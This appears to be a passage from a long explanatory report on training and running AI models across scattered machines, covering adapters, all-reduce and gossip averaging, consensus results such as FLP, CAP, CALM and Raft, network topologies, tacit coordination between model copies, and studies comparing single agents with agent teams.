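An owner can adjust an existing model by leaving its parameters unchanged and training a small addition to them, usually with low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. A typical table of parameters in Llama 3 70B has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, or 67 million numbers. LoRA represents the change to this table as the product of two thin tables, for example one with 16 columns and one with 16 rows. Together they have 262,144 numbers, 256 times fewer than the full table. Adding such pairs to all the main tables in the model's layers takes about 207 million parameters, 0.3% of the model.

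On a slow connection of 60 Mbps, the full 140 GB model takes 5.2 hours to send. An adapter with 200 million parameters is 400 MB at 16 bits per parameter and takes 53 seconds. The machines need the full model only once, before they start, and can then exchange adapters every few minutes.

Averaging adapters is harder than averaging whole models, because each adapter changes the model by the product of its two thin tables. If each table were a single number, one machine might have 1 and 1 while another had 3 and 3. Their changes to the model would be 1 × 1 = 1 and 3 × 3 = 9, which average to 5, but averaging the tables first gives 2 × 2 = 4. The machines can avoid this error by keeping one table fixed and training only the other, though this restricts what the adapter can learn. An adapter this small can also make only a limited range of changes. That's often enough to teach a model a format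 or a skill close to those it already has, but it can't replace the original training.

### Who calculates the average?

The simplest way to average updates is to send them all to a central server. The server has to receive an update from every machine and send each one a copy of the result. With 1,000 machines and updates of 140 GB, that is 140 terabytes in each direction. The server would need a 60 Gbps link to receive the data as fast as home connections can send it. A data centre can have such a link, so a central server is possible, but it carries 1,000 times as much traffic as any other machine.

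A ring all-reduce adds up the machines' updates without a server. With four machines in a ring, each divides its update into quarters. In each of the first three exchanges, every machine sends one quarter to its neighbour, which adds its own numbers for that quarter and passes on the sum in the next exchange. Each machine then has the complete total for a different quarter. In three more exchanges, the machines pass these totals around the ring until each has all four. Each machine has then sent six quarters, or 1.5 times the size of the update.

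With n machines, each sends 2(n − 1)/n times the size of the update, which is never more than twice the size. With 1,000 machines and updates of 140 GB, each would send nearly 280 GB, which takes about 10 hours at 60 Mbps. The 1,998 exchanges would add only 50 seconds of latency at 25 ms each. Latency hardly affects averaging, because the machines send a lot of data in each exchange.

In a ring, all the machines have to wait for the slowest link, and one failure interrupts the whole exchange. In Prime Intellect's run, links sometimes became slow for no apparent reason, so the company's software kept measuring them and rearranging the ring to make its slowest link as fast as possible. If a machine failed during an exchange, the others tried again without it. *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* uses an alternative to the ring in which each machine averages a different slice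 of the parameters for everyone. This also keeps the traffic per machine roughly constant as the network grows.

### Can the copies do without a common average?

In a ring, every machine has to take part in every synchronisation. In gossip methods, each machine averages with only one or a few others at a time, so a slow or failed machine delays only its partners.

Pluralis' *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* explains that the machines then have to average their parameters, because averaging only gradients would make the copies diverge. Machines with different partners would receive different updates, and nothing would remove the differences that built up. Averaging parameters reduces these differences directly. In a large network with no training between exchanges, each round of random pairing would halve the variance among the copies on average. Training keeps adding differences, so the copies never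 become identical, but they can stay close. NoLoCo, a method published in 2025, pairs each copy with a random partner in this way.

Copies mix faster when they average in planned pairs than in random ones. Suppose four copies have the values 0, 4, 8 and 12 for one parameter. If the first two average with each other, and the last two do the same, the values become 2, 2, 10 and 10. If each copy then averages with one from the other pair, all four have the value 6, which is the average of the original values. Engineers call this pattern a butterfly. It needs ten rounds for 1,024 machines, whereas a ring needs 2,046 rounds.

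A machine sends its whole model in each butterfly round, so ten rounds in a row would take five times as much traffic as a ring. If the machines train between rounds instead, each synchronisation is a single round and takes half the traffic of a ring, and every copy's contribution still reaches all the others within ten rounds. Core Automation, an AI company, described butterfly mixing for its own training in a November 2026 report.

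Koneputugodage (2026) describes Pluralis' method, which combines gossip with DiLoCo. The machines make some exchanges in the background while they train, and stop and wait for others, which makes the copies more similar. Developers can choose how much to use each kind, trading computing time against the stability of training. The method tolerates delays and failed connections because a missed exchange makes the copies somewhat less similar but doesn't stop the run.

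### How well do scattered training runs work?

Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, in 42 days in late 2024. It used up to 14 servers with eight H100s each in North America, Europe and Asia, with connections of 0.5 to 4 Gbps. The servers synchronised with a ring all-reduce after every 100 batches, which took 38 minutes to process. Jaghouar and colleagues measured how long the servers spent synchronising:

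| Location of servers | Median time to synchronise | Share of time spent computing |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.7 minutes | 96% |
| United States and Europe | 6.4 minutes | 86% |
| Three continents | 7.8 minutes | 83% |

(Elsewhere, the report gives averages of about 2 minutes for the United States and 10 minutes for all three continents.) Nearly all of this time came from limited bandwidth. A ring of 14 servers needs 26 exchanges, so even a latency of 100 ms per exchange adds less than 3 seconds in total.

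INTELLECT-1 performed about as well as expected for its size and training. It answered 37.5% of questions correctly on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, compared with 35.1% for Meta's older LLaMA-7B, which was trained on the same amount of text. Newer models did much better, but most had far more training. This comparison can't show exactly how much the slow connections hurt its performance, because the models also used different data. A better test would have compared INTELLECT-1 with a copy trained on the same text in one data centre.

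No server averaged the updates, but the run still had a service hub. Every machine sent a signal to a central store every two seconds, and the software removed any machine that sent nothing for six seconds. New machines downloaded the current model from one of the others, so they didn't need a central copy. The run usually survived the loss of a machine, but when 4 of 12 dropped out at once, the team went back to an earlier saved version.

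Google's newer Decoupled DiLoCo is designed to handle failures on a much larger scale. Douillard explains that its islands of chips don't wait for each other, so a failure in one doesn't stop the rest. NeuronFeed's *Google DeepMind unveils Decoupled DiLoCo for distributed AI training* reports a simulation with 1.2 million chips and frequent failures, in which Decoupled DiLoCo kept 88% of its efficiency, compared with 27% for conventional training. The islands send their updates to a central synchroniser, which merges them once enough have arrived. Google chose to use this hub even though the updates are small enough to average without one. The synchroniser makes it easier to combine islands of different speeds, because it can give more weight to those that have processed more text.

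Core Automation reports training across two sites about 9,000 miles apart with a 25 Gbps link. Light needs at least 72 ms to cover that distance in fibre, so the run is a good test of latency. It's a weaker test of bandwidth, because the link is over 400 times as fast as a typical home upload and could send 140 GB in 45 seconds. Only the company has reported these results, and a run with two sites can't show how well the method would work across hundreds of sites.

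### Reinforcement learning needs less contact

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training makes it more likely to give the kinds of answers that scored well. Most of the computing goes into generating answers, which machines can do separately. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes how Prime Intellect used this to improve a 32-billion-parameter model at mathematics and programming.

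Volunteers' machines around the world generated answers and uploaded them. Trusted machines checked a sample, and a central cluster used the accepted answers to update the model. The cluster then sent the new version to relay servers, and the volunteers' machines downloaded it from there. They did about 4.5 times as much computing as the central cluster.

Traffic was heavy only toward the machines. Each new version of the model was 62 GB and took 14 minutes on average to reach them, at about 590 Mbps. A batch of 4,096 answers going back would have taken up only about 160 MB as plain text, even if every answer had been 10,000 tokens long. If a 400 MB adapter were sent instead of the full model, it would arrive in under six seconds at the same speed.

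The volunteers' machines kept generating answers with a version of the model at least two updates old while the cluster trained and the newest version was on its way. In an earlier test with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the team found that answers from versions up to four updates old were just as useful for training.

INTELLECT-2 depended on several hubs. The central cluster did all the learning, relay servers passed on every new version of the model, an orchestrator assigned tasks, and a discovery service kept a list of the machines. But bandwidth and latency weren't the main reasons for using these hubs. Jaghouar and colleagues considered letting volunteers' machines pass the model to each other, but rejected this because it would have revealed the machines' internet addresses and exposed them to attacks. They also said that the orchestrator and discovery service could cause the whole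 system to fail, and planned to replace them with a peer-to-peer design.

### How much does scattering cost?

DiLoCo becomes less efficient as more machines take part. In experiments, going from one machine to eight had the same effect as dividing the training computation by 1.5. If every eightfold increase has the same effect, the reduction for 10,000 machines is 1.5 to the power of 4.4, or about 6, which is Epoch AI's guess. The 10,000 machines would then achieve about as much as 1,700 in one place. Nobody has tested this with anything near 10,000 machines, so the real loss could be much larger or smaller.

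A sixfold penalty is smaller than the existing gap in computing power. Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the largest models trained from scratch over the internet had used about 1,000 times less computation than the largest models overall. The biggest active network it found, Templar, was training the 72-billion-parameter Covenant-72B and was about 300 times slower than a leading data centre.

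Scattered training was growing about 20-fold a year, compared with 5-fold for the largest models. At those rates it would catch up in five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts that this growth can last, because the networks would have to recruit an enormous number of machines. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, could have done about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, roughly enough for GPT-4 but far too little for the largest models of 2025. Payment can attract more equipment, as it has in the Bitcoin network, whose machines are worth about $30 billion. That sum would buy enough AI chips to train a model larger than any at the time. So bandwidth may be a smaller obstacle than persuading people to contribute their machines.

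Updating an existing AI takes far less computation than training one from scratch. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token. Adjusting a model of 70 billion parameters with 100 million tokens of new text therefore takes 4.2 × 10¹⁹ operations, or about 29 hours on one H100 at 40% of its peak speed. The largest training runs of 2025 used about ten million times as much computation. Reinforcement learning would take more than this example because the model also has to generate the answers. Still, an owner whose scattered machines could never train a frontier model from scratch might easily update one.

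### What if the copies never synchronise?

Copies that never exchange updates can keep learning, but each learns only from its own data. If one of 1,000 copies learns something, the other 999 must each learn it separately, unless the copies share it in some other way.

The copies could share the data instead of the parameters. One hundred million tokens take up about 400 MB as text, the same as the adapter. If every copy trained on the same text in the same order, with identical software and hardware, the copies would stay almost the same without averaging their parameters, although small rounding differences between machines would build up over time. But each copy would have to repeat all the work, so 1,000 copies would use 29,000 GPU-hours, when one copy could have used 29 and sent the result to the rest.

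Copies that have trained separately for a long time are harder to combine. Suppose the first unit in a layer responds to dates and the second responds to names, but in another copy their positions are reversed. Both copies work equally well, but averaging them produces two units that each respond weakly to both dates and names. This is a serious problem for models trained separately from the start. Copies of the same trained model usually stay similar enough to combine for longer. Prime Intellect improved INTELLECT-1 by merging several versions that it had fine-tuned separately.

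Copies with different parameters can work together by exchanging text, just as agents built on different companies' models can. Sharing parts of a model is riskier, because an adapter trained for one version may work badly with another, and a pipeline may work badly if its machines hold layers from different versions. In INTELLECT-2, each volunteer's machine therefore computed a checksum, a short code calculated from the whole file, for the model it had downloaded and compared it with one published by the central cluster. Without such a cluster, the machines would need another way to agree on which version is current.

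## Can many machines agree without a leader?

Machines that share a model have to agree on which version is current, which machine does which job and when a job is finished. A deciding hub can make these decisions for all of them. The machines can also agree without one, but that usually takes more messages or more time.

### Combining a value from every machine

Suppose 1,024 machines have each counted the errors in their part of a large file, and every machine needs the total. A message between any two of them takes 100 ms.

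If one machine acts as a centre, the other 1,023 send it their numbers and it sends each of them the total. This takes 2,046 messages and two hops, or 0.2 seconds. If every machine instead sends its number to all the others, the total is ready after one hop, or 0.1 seconds, but this takes 1,024 × 1,023 = 1,047,552 messages.

Pairwise exchange needs far fewer messages. It works like butterfly mixing of model parameters, except that each machine adds its partner's number to its own instead of averaging the two. After ten rounds, each machine has the sum of all 1,024 numbers. That takes 10,240 messages and 1 second.

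The machines could also form 32 groups of 32. Each group has a local centre that adds up the group's numbers. One local centre then adds up the subtotals and sends the total back down.

| Method | Messages | Time | Most messages sent by one machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through a centre | 2,046 | 0.2 s | 1,023 |
| Through 32 local centres | 2,046 | 0.4 s | 62 |
| Everyone to everyone | 1,047,552 | 0.1 s | 1,023 |
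| Pairwise exchange | 10,240 | 1 s | 10 |

These times include only latency, which is reasonable for a single number but not for large messages. If each message were 1 MB and every machine had a 60 Mbps upload, the centre would need 136 seconds just to send out the results, while pairwise exchange would take 2.3 seconds. On these connections, the centre is faster only for messages of up to about 6 KB, or two pages of text. A centre is therefore useful when latency is high, but a poor choice when bandwidth is low.

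### Random exchanges

Pairwise exchange works only if every machine keeps to the schedule. If one fails just before the last round, its partner has the sum of only half the numbers.

Gossip tolerates such failures better because each machine picks its partners at random. Suppose one machine has some news, and each machine that has the news sends it to one random machine per round. At first, the number of machines with the news almost doubles each round, so most machines have it after about ten rounds. After that, many messages go to machines that already have it. A machine without the news has about a 37% chance of being missed in a given round, so reaching the last machines takes about seven more rounds. The whole process takes about 17 rounds, or 1.7 seconds. Losing one message in ten adds only one or two rounds.

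Gossip needs a different method for totals, because a number that arrives by two routes would be counted twice. The machines can average their numbers in random pairs, as they do with model parameters, which leaves the total unchanged. Since each round halves the variance on average, about 20 rounds make the differences a thousand times smaller. Each machine then multiplies its result by 1,024, the number of machines, to estimate the total. If a machine fails, its current number is lost, which changes the estimate slightly but doesn't stop the others.

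The result is approximate, and no machine receives a signal that the process is finished. That is good enough to estimate an error count but not to decide which of two rival updates becomes version 8 of a model. *Information exchange and the robustness of organizational networks* (Dodds, Watts and Sabel, 2003) calls adding up numbers "trivially decomposable", because machines can add separate parts and combine the subtotals. A choice between two updates has no such subtotals, so if half the machines adopt one and half adopt the other, averaging their choices doesn't produce a decision.

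### What if a machine doesn't answer?

A machine that doesn't answer may have crashed, or its message may just be late. The others can't always tell which.

*Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, 1982) proves that no protocol can guarantee agreement if messages can be delayed without limit and even one machine can fail. In the proof, the machines must all choose the same value, 0 or 1, and every protocol for this task can run forever without reaching a decision.

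The proof starts with the machines' initial preferences. If all prefer 0, a sensible protocol chooses 0, and if all prefer 1, it chooses 1. If the preferences switch from 0 to 1 one machine at a time, at some point a single machine's switch changes the result. But if that machine crashes at the start, the others receive the same messages in both cases and must make the same choice. So in at least one of the two cases, the initial preferences alone don't determine the result. The proof also shows that from any undecided state, some order of messages leads to another undecided state. An unlucky series of delays can therefore postpone the decision forever.

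A leader doesn't solve this problem, because the leader may be the machine that fails. The problem comes from delays with no upper limit rather than from distance, since such delays can occur between neighbouring racks as well as between continents. If every message arrived within 100 ms, a machine that stayed silent for longer would certainly have crashed, and Fischer and colleagues point out that solutions exist for such synchronous systems. In practice, delays are extremely unlikely to prevent agreement forever, and protocols can make this even less likely by adding some randomness.

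### What if the network splits?

Suppose a cable failure stops all messages between the machines in Europe and those in America. The American machines then adopt version 8 of the model, and somebody asks a European machine which version is current. It can answer "version 7", which is out of date, or give no answer until the cable works again.

In *Brewer's Conjecture and the Feasibility of Consistent, Available, Partition-Tolerant Web Services*, Gilbert and Lynch (2002) proved that no system can guarantee both consistency and availability while its network is split, or partitioned. Consistency here means that every read returns the latest value, and availability means that every working machine answers every request. The result is called the CAP theorem, after consistency, availability and partition tolerance.

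A system can choose consistency by keeping the record at a hub. All the answers then agree, but machines that have lost contact with the hub get no answer. Designers can also prepare for a network split by dividing responsibility in advance. If two booking agents each receive half the unsold seats, both can keep selling after the connection fails, and neither can sell a seat that the other has sold.

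People often apply the theorem too widely. *Complete CALM* (Hellerstein, 2026) points out that the original proof covers only one strict guarantee, roughly that all the machines behave like a single up-to-date record. Many tasks don't need that guarantee.

### Which tasks need coordination?

A machine that has received version 8 can safely announce that version 8 exists, because no later message can make this false. Announcing that version 8 is the newest would be unsafe, because version 9 may be on its way.

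*Keeping CALM* (Hellerstein and Alvaro, 2019) explains the CALM theorem, which generalises this difference. According to the theorem, a program can give consistent results without coordination if and only if it is monotonic, meaning that new information can add to its output but never remove anything from it. Coordination here means waiting for other machines for reasons other than needing their data, and it doesn't have to involve a hub.

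Deadlock detection and garbage collection illustrate the theorem. In a deadlock, two jobs wait for each other. Once a machine has evidence of both waits, it can report the deadlock, since nothing the other machines send will change that conclusion. Garbage collection deletes data that no program refers to any more. A machine with no reference to a file must hear from all the others before deleting it, because one of them may still have a reference.

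Programmers can sometimes redesign a task so that it needs less coordination. Amazon stored each shopping cart on several servers, which could receive a customer's changes in different orders. If one server received "add book" before "remove book" and another received them in reverse, they could end up with different carts. Amazon solved this by keeping two lists, one of additions and one of removals, and only ever adding to them. The servers could then merge their lists in any order and get the same cart.

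Checkout still needed coordination, because a server might process an order before all the changes had arrived. In a later design, the customer's browser sends a list of every change that came before the order. Each server waits until it has everything on the list, so it doesn't need to ask the other servers whether anything is missing.

Avoiding coordination can save a lot of time even when distances are tiny. Hellerstein and Alvaro report that some advanced data stores running on many processors spent 90% of their time waiting for coordination. A store called Anna, which avoided coordination, was over a hundred times faster.

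The theorem depends on its assumptions about the network. *A Datalog-based Computational Model for Coordination-free, Data-Parallel Systems* (2014) shows that some non-monotonic tasks also count as coordination-free when machines work in synchronised rounds and broadcast to everyone. No message is still in transit at the end of a round, so a machine can infer that any message it hasn't received was never sent. But keeping the rounds synchronised is itself a form of coordination.

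Hellerstein's 2026 paper extends the theorem to tasks with several acceptable results, such as choosing a leader. It identifies the decisions that require coordination, which Hellerstein calls commitments. A commitment rules out a result that was still possible and isn't included in any remaining result. For example, suppose three machines vote between plans A and B. After two votes for A, any machine that has received them can announce that A has won, because the third vote can't change the result. After one vote for each plan, a machine can safely announce only that there is no winner yet. Closing the vote at that point would be a commitment, since either plan could still have won.

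A distributed AI can do much of its work without coordination. Its machines can collect facts, report bugs or pool solutions in any order. They need coordination to choose between rival updates, to give a job to exactly one machine or to declare a search finished. Even then, they can limit coordination to a small part of the system. In a common design, a shared log fixes the order of all changes, and every machine applies them in that order without further coordination.

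### A leader that the others can replace

Many systems keep such a log with the help of a leader. Ongaro and Ousterhout (2014), in *In Search of an Understandable Consensus Algorithm*, introduced Raft, a protocol in which the machines elect a leader and replace it if it fails. The election works like this:

1. The leader regularly sends the others a short message, called a heartbeat.
2. If a machine receives no heartbeat for a certain time, it starts a new term with a higher number, votes for itself and asks the others for their votes.
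3. Each machine can vote once per term. A candidate with votes from more than half of all the machines becomes the leader.
4. If the old leader comes back, it receives a message with the higher term number and becomes an ordinary member again.

Any two majorities share at least one machine, and each machine can vote only once per term, so a term never has two leaders. *The Raft Consensus Algorithm* (2016), a set of slides, notes that some terms have no leader because the votes are split. The machines then try again. Each waits a random time before it stands for election, which makes repeated split votes unlikely.

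The leader adds a change to the log and sends it to the others. The change becomes final once a majority has stored it. Machines do not vote for a candidate whose log is behind their own, so a new leader always has every final change.

With 100 ms per hop, a timeout of 2 seconds would leave enough time for a few late heartbeats, and collecting votes would take another 0.2 seconds. Losing the leader would therefore stop new decisions for about 2 seconds. A shorter timeout would speed up recovery but cause unnecessary elections whenever the network was slow.

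Raft needs a majority of the machines to be able to communicate with each other. If 1,024 machines split into groups of 600 and 424, the larger group can elect a leader, while the smaller one can't make decisions until the connection returns. If they split into three roughly equal groups, no group has a majority, so none can elect a leader or make decisions. Under the CAP theorem, a system split this way must give up either consistency or availability, and Raft gives up availability.

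In practice, only a few machines usually vote, and the rest follow their decisions. With five voters, the system survives the loss of any two but not of three. No single machine is indispensable, but the five together are a deciding hub for all the others. Raft also works reliably only if the voters follow the protocol. If some might send false information, the system needs a different method, which uses more messages.

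### Agreement without any leader

Machines can also decide without electing a leader. In one simple method, each machine sends its vote to all the others and adopts the majority's choice. If a machine receives no clear majority, it tosses a coin to choose its next vote. This doesn't contradict the theorem by Fischer and colleagues, because ties could still continue forever, though the probability of that shrinks towards zero with more rounds.

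When 1,024 machines vote without a leader, each round takes over a million messages, compared with about 2,000 for a decision by a Raft leader. With five machines, the counts are 20 and 8, a difference that hardly matters. Leaderless agreement is therefore practical for a small group, but it takes a great many messages in a large group where every machine votes.

Without a leader, the machines never have to wait for an election after a failure. A request also doesn't have to travel to a distant leader first, so a decision can be faster if no proposals conflict. But if two machines propose different changes at the same time, the group needs extra rounds to settle the conflict. A leader avoids this by putting all the proposals in order as they arrive.

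Machines can sometimes use a fixed rule instead of voting. For example, they could agree in advance that the update with the lowest checksum wins. Each machine then picks the winner by itself, and machines that have received the same updates pick the same one. But an update with a lower checksum might arrive later, so the machines need to coordinate if the choice has to be final.

### When is a centre the best shape for a network?

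A centre keeps routes short but can become overloaded. Guimerà, Díaz-Guilera and colleagues (2002), in *Optimal network topologies for local search with congestion*, calculated which of these effects matters more. They considered networks of 32 nodes with a fixed number of links. Each node had information only about its direct neighbours, so it sent a message straight to its destination if that was a neighbour and otherwise passed it to a random neighbour. A computer program repeatedly rearranged the links to find the network with the shortest average delivery time.

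Guimerà and colleagues found that the best network under light traffic was a star, in which all routes run through the centre and no destination is more than two steps away. Under heavy traffic, the best network was one in which all nodes had about the same number of links and carried about the same load. They found no level of traffic at which a network between these two was best.

Congestion has such a strong effect because queues grow faster than traffic. In this model, the average number of messages at a node is u/(1 − u), where u is the fraction of its capacity in use. That is one message at 50% of capacity, nine at 90%, and 99 at 99%. In a star of 32 nodes, almost every message passes through the centre. If the centre can forward one message per step, its queue grows without limit when the other nodes each send more than about one message every 30 steps.

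Adding layers of coordinators doesn't solve this problem if messages between branches still have to go through the top. In *Search and Congestion in Complex Networks*, Arenas, Cabrales and colleagues simulated a seven-level tree in which each node above the bottom level had five nodes directly below it. The tree had 19,531 nodes but became congested when they sent more than about 2.5 new messages per step in total.

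Both models give the centre the same capacity as any other node, although a real hub can be a data centre with far faster links. The random search in Guimerà and colleagues' model also favours a star, whereas on the internet a machine that has another's address can contact it directly. The model's result fits best when a machine needs something, such as a file or a skill, and has no information about which other machine has it.

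Dodds and colleagues looked for networks that could survive failures as well as congestion. They started with a hierarchy of about 3,900 nodes on six levels, again with five subordinates each, and added extra links in different patterns. Some patterns connected only members of the same team, others connected nodes at random, and one connected only the nodes near the top. Another, which they called a multiscale network, connected nodes at every level, with the most extra links at the top.

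Dodds and colleagues then estimated how large each type of network could become before its busiest node was overloaded, giving nodes the same capacity in every case:

| Where the extra links go | Largest size |
|---|---|
| Between random nodes | 1,600 |
| Within teams | 1,800 |
| Between random nodes in different divisions | 2,400 |
| Near the top | 5,500 |
| At every level (multiscale) | 9,300 |

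Multiscale networks needed only about one extra link per node to get most of this benefit. When nodes failed, they also stayed connected almost as well as random networks did. When Dodds and colleagues removed nodes from the top down, the rest began to break apart only after the top four of the six levels were gone. Those four levels contain just 156 nodes, or 4% of the total, so this result is less impressive than it sounds.

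The advantage depends on how much the nodes have to communicate. If each team can work alone, all these networks handle congestion equally well, and if the nodes send no messages, a plain hierarchy is best because it has the fewest links. The model leaves out distance, so it can't show whether extra links across an ocean would be worth their latency. But it shows that a system can keep a hierarchy for organising work without sending most of its messages through the top.

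### Can copies agree without sending anything?

Identical copies of a model can sometimes agree without exchanging messages. If they receive the same input and use the same random numbers, they produce the same output, apart from occasional differences caused by rounding. Each copy can therefore predict the others' decisions from its own.

People can do something similar without being identical. If two people will win a prize for naming the same number from 1 to 100, they often choose 1, 50 or 100 because these stand out. The economist Thomas Schelling called such choices focal points.

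*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 language models on 28 questions of this kind, which researchers had earlier given to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. It measured the chance that two randomly chosen players give the same answer. For example, if eight of ten players choose one answer and two choose another, the chance is (8 × 7 + 2 × 1)/(10 × 9), or about 64%.

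When told simply to pick an answer, the main group of seven models matched each other more often than people did. When told to coordinate, the models did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones. Models from the same family agreed more often than a mixed group, which suggests that copies of a single model would do well too.

More reasoning didn't help. One model often wrote a long argument and then chose the first option on its list. That rule would work if all the players had the same list, but Aharon and colleagues had shuffled the options, so even identical copies with this habit would choose different answers if their lists began with different options.

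A small chance of disagreement also matters more in a large group. If each of 1,024 copies independently makes the obvious choice 99% of the time, about ten of them will choose something else. The chance that all of them agree is about 1 in 29,000.

Sometimes the copies need to make different choices. If 1,024 identical copies have to divide 1,024 jobs and all reason in the same way, they may all choose the same job. If each chooses at random, about 377 jobs will be left undone. Giving each copy a number when it starts solves the problem, because copy 5 can take job 5 without asking the others. But the copies can't replace one that fails unless they find out about the failure.

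Differences in what the copies have observed are harder to deal with. Aharon and colleagues show that two players may have no common focal point if different options stand out to them. Copies of one model can end up in this position after a few hours on different tasks, even though they still have the same parameters and goals.

Researchers study such cases as decentralised decision problems, in which several agents share a goal but each acts on its own observations. The agents can agree beforehand on a plan that tells each of them what to do after anything it might observe. But the number of possible plans grows extremely fast. If an agent chooses between two actions five times and makes one of two observations between choices, its plan must cover 31 possible situations. That allows 2³¹, or about 2 billion, plans for one agent and about 5 × 10¹⁸ combinations for two.

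Even the best plan can't give an agent information it lacks. Suppose two copies must decide whether to shut down a service that may be under attack, and the service works only if both make the same choice. The chance of an attack is 50%, and each copy has an independent warning signal that is right 90% of the time. If each follows its own signal, they make different choices 18% of the time. If they agree beforehand to ignore the signals and never shut down, they always make the same choice, but it's wrong half the time.

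A single message improves on both plans. If the first copy sends its signal to the second and both follow it, they always make the same choice and are right 90% of the time. This makes the first copy a very small deciding hub. Three copies can do without a hub if each sends its signal to the other two and follows the majority of the three signals. As long as all six messages arrive, the copies always agree and are right 97% of the time.

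## Do teams of AI agents work better with a coordinator?

Agents that work together mostly send each other text, which is far smaller than parameters or activations. An agent that writes 100 tokens per second produces about 400 bytes per second, so a home connection with a 60 Mbps upload could carry the text of about 18,000 agents. Latency hardly matters either, since a 500-token message takes 5 seconds to write at this speed and sending it across the Atlantic adds 0.035 seconds.

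Reading is a much bigger problem. Suppose 1,000 agents work on one project and each reads everything the others write. Together they write 100,000 tokens per second, which is only 3.2 Mbps. But a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context, and even a context of a million tokens would be full after ten seconds. Reading also takes computing power. By Prasanna's formula, one H100 at half its peak speed can read about 3,500 tokens per second for a model with 70 billion parameters, so each agent would need nearly 30 H100s to keep up with the others.

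To solve this problem, the agents have to read a smaller share of what the others write. They can filter it, for example by posting results on a shared board and searching the board for what they need, or divide the work so that most of them never need each other's text. Perfect links wouldn't solve the problem, and neither would faster agents, because they would write more as well as read more.

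Agents can also form a hierarchy. Suppose the 1,000 agents work in 32 groups, and each agent sends its group's leader one token of summary for every 100 tokens it writes. Each leader then receives about 31 tokens per second, and at that rate a million-token context would take nine hours to fill. The leaders can report to a coordinator in the same way.

The hierarchy is the only one of these arrangements with a deciding hub. A shared board is a relay hub, and agents that divide the work by a rule fixed in advance need no hub. So limits on how much agents can read are a reason to organise a large team, but they don't show that it needs a coordinator.

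### Comparing teams on the same tasks

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

- In an independent team, the agents work alone and a program joins their answers together without comparing them.
- In a centralised team, a coordinator hands out subtasks, then checks and combines the results.
- In a decentralised team, the agents discuss the task with each other over several rounds until they agree.
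- A hybrid team has a coordinator, but its agents also exchange some messages directly.

The researchers, from Google and MIT, tested 260 combinations of model, team and type of task, up from 180 in an earlier version. They used nine models, the newest being GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each team had the same total budget as the single agent, so each member could do less work. The table gives average success rates for five of the six types of task and omits the hybrid teams.

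| Task | Single agent | Centralised | Decentralised | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | 61% | 55% |
| Web browsing | 32% | 32% | 35% | 21% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 62% | 66% | 56% |
| Fixing software | 52% | 51% | 49% | 44% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | 28% | 33% | 17% |

The largest improvement was in financial analysis, where centralised teams succeeded 80.8% more often than a single agent. The coordinator contributed little to this, since decentralised teams improved by 74.5% and even independent teams by 57%. Most of the benefit came from having several agents, because the work divides easily. For example, one agent can read a company's official filings while another looks for news about regulation.

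On web browsing, decentralised teams did 9.2% better than a single agent, while centralised teams did about as well as a single agent. The Minecraft tasks consist of a few steps that must happen in order, and every kind of team did worse on them than a single agent, by 39% to 70%. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, put the stone in place and crafted the wall. A centralised team had one agent research the recipe and another check the inventory, which every agent could already see. Only the third agent did anything useful, and the messages between them used up much of the budget.

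Kim and colleagues also report that independent teams amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, compared with 7.8 for decentralised teams and 4.4 for centralised ones. These figures are estimates of the extra work caused by coordination failures, rather than counts of wrong answers, and are based on records of each run. The teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as a single agent. After allowing for other differences between the teams, the researchers found that error amplification by itself had no significant effect on success.

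Agents in centralised teams overlooked previously established facts at a rate of 8.3%, compared with 11.2% in decentralised teams and 24.1% in independent ones. Discussion among equals therefore prevented most of the oversights that a coordinator's checks did.

The researchers built a statistical model to predict each combination's success rate. On combinations not used to build it, the model explained only 37% of the variation. It was better at choosing between arrangements, and picked the best one 87% of the time. The most robust pattern, according to Kim and colleagues, is that extra agents tend to worsen performance once a single agent succeeds at more than about 45% of the tasks. One exception is the office tasks, where decentralised teams did slightly better than a single agent that already succeeded 63% of the time.

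Larger teams also spent more of their effort on coordination. A single agent needed 7 turns on average, and a formula fitted to the results predicts 157 turns for a team of ten, though this is an extrapolation because the largest teams studied had nine members. This overhead matters less if the owner can give each new agent its own budget, as operators of large teams usually do.

### Does it help to assign the jobs beforehand?

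A team can be slow because of the task itself. Amdahl's law, a standard result in computing, gives the greatest speedup that s workers can achieve if they can do a fraction p of the work at the same time:

speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If five agents can do 90% of the work in parallel, they can finish up to 3.6 times as fast as one. If they can do only 20% in parallel, they can finish at most 1.2 times as fast, however well they cooperate.

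*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) measured how far teams fall short of this limit. Each team had up to five identical agents, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2, and wrote a program with 20 small parts. The researchers assigned the parts to agents beforehand in one experiment, and let the agents discuss and choose their own parts in the other.

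| Median result | Jobs assigned beforehand | Jobs chosen by the agents |
|---|---|---|
| Speed compared with one agent | 1.36 times | 0.88 times |
| Failed tests | 4 | 19 |
| Delay caused by the slowest agent in each round | 2.64 s | 1.42 s |

Teams that organised themselves were typically slower than a single agent. Their agents edited the same file at the same time, overwrote each other's finished work and started parts that relied on code nobody had written yet. They also sent more messages, especially in larger teams, and spent more rounds talking without finishing anything. Their one advantage was that fast agents could take over jobs from slow ones.

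Even with assigned jobs, a team wasn't always worth using. When most parts of a task had to be done in order, these teams used 5.8 times as many tokens as a single agent, on average, and worked only 1.13 times as fast.

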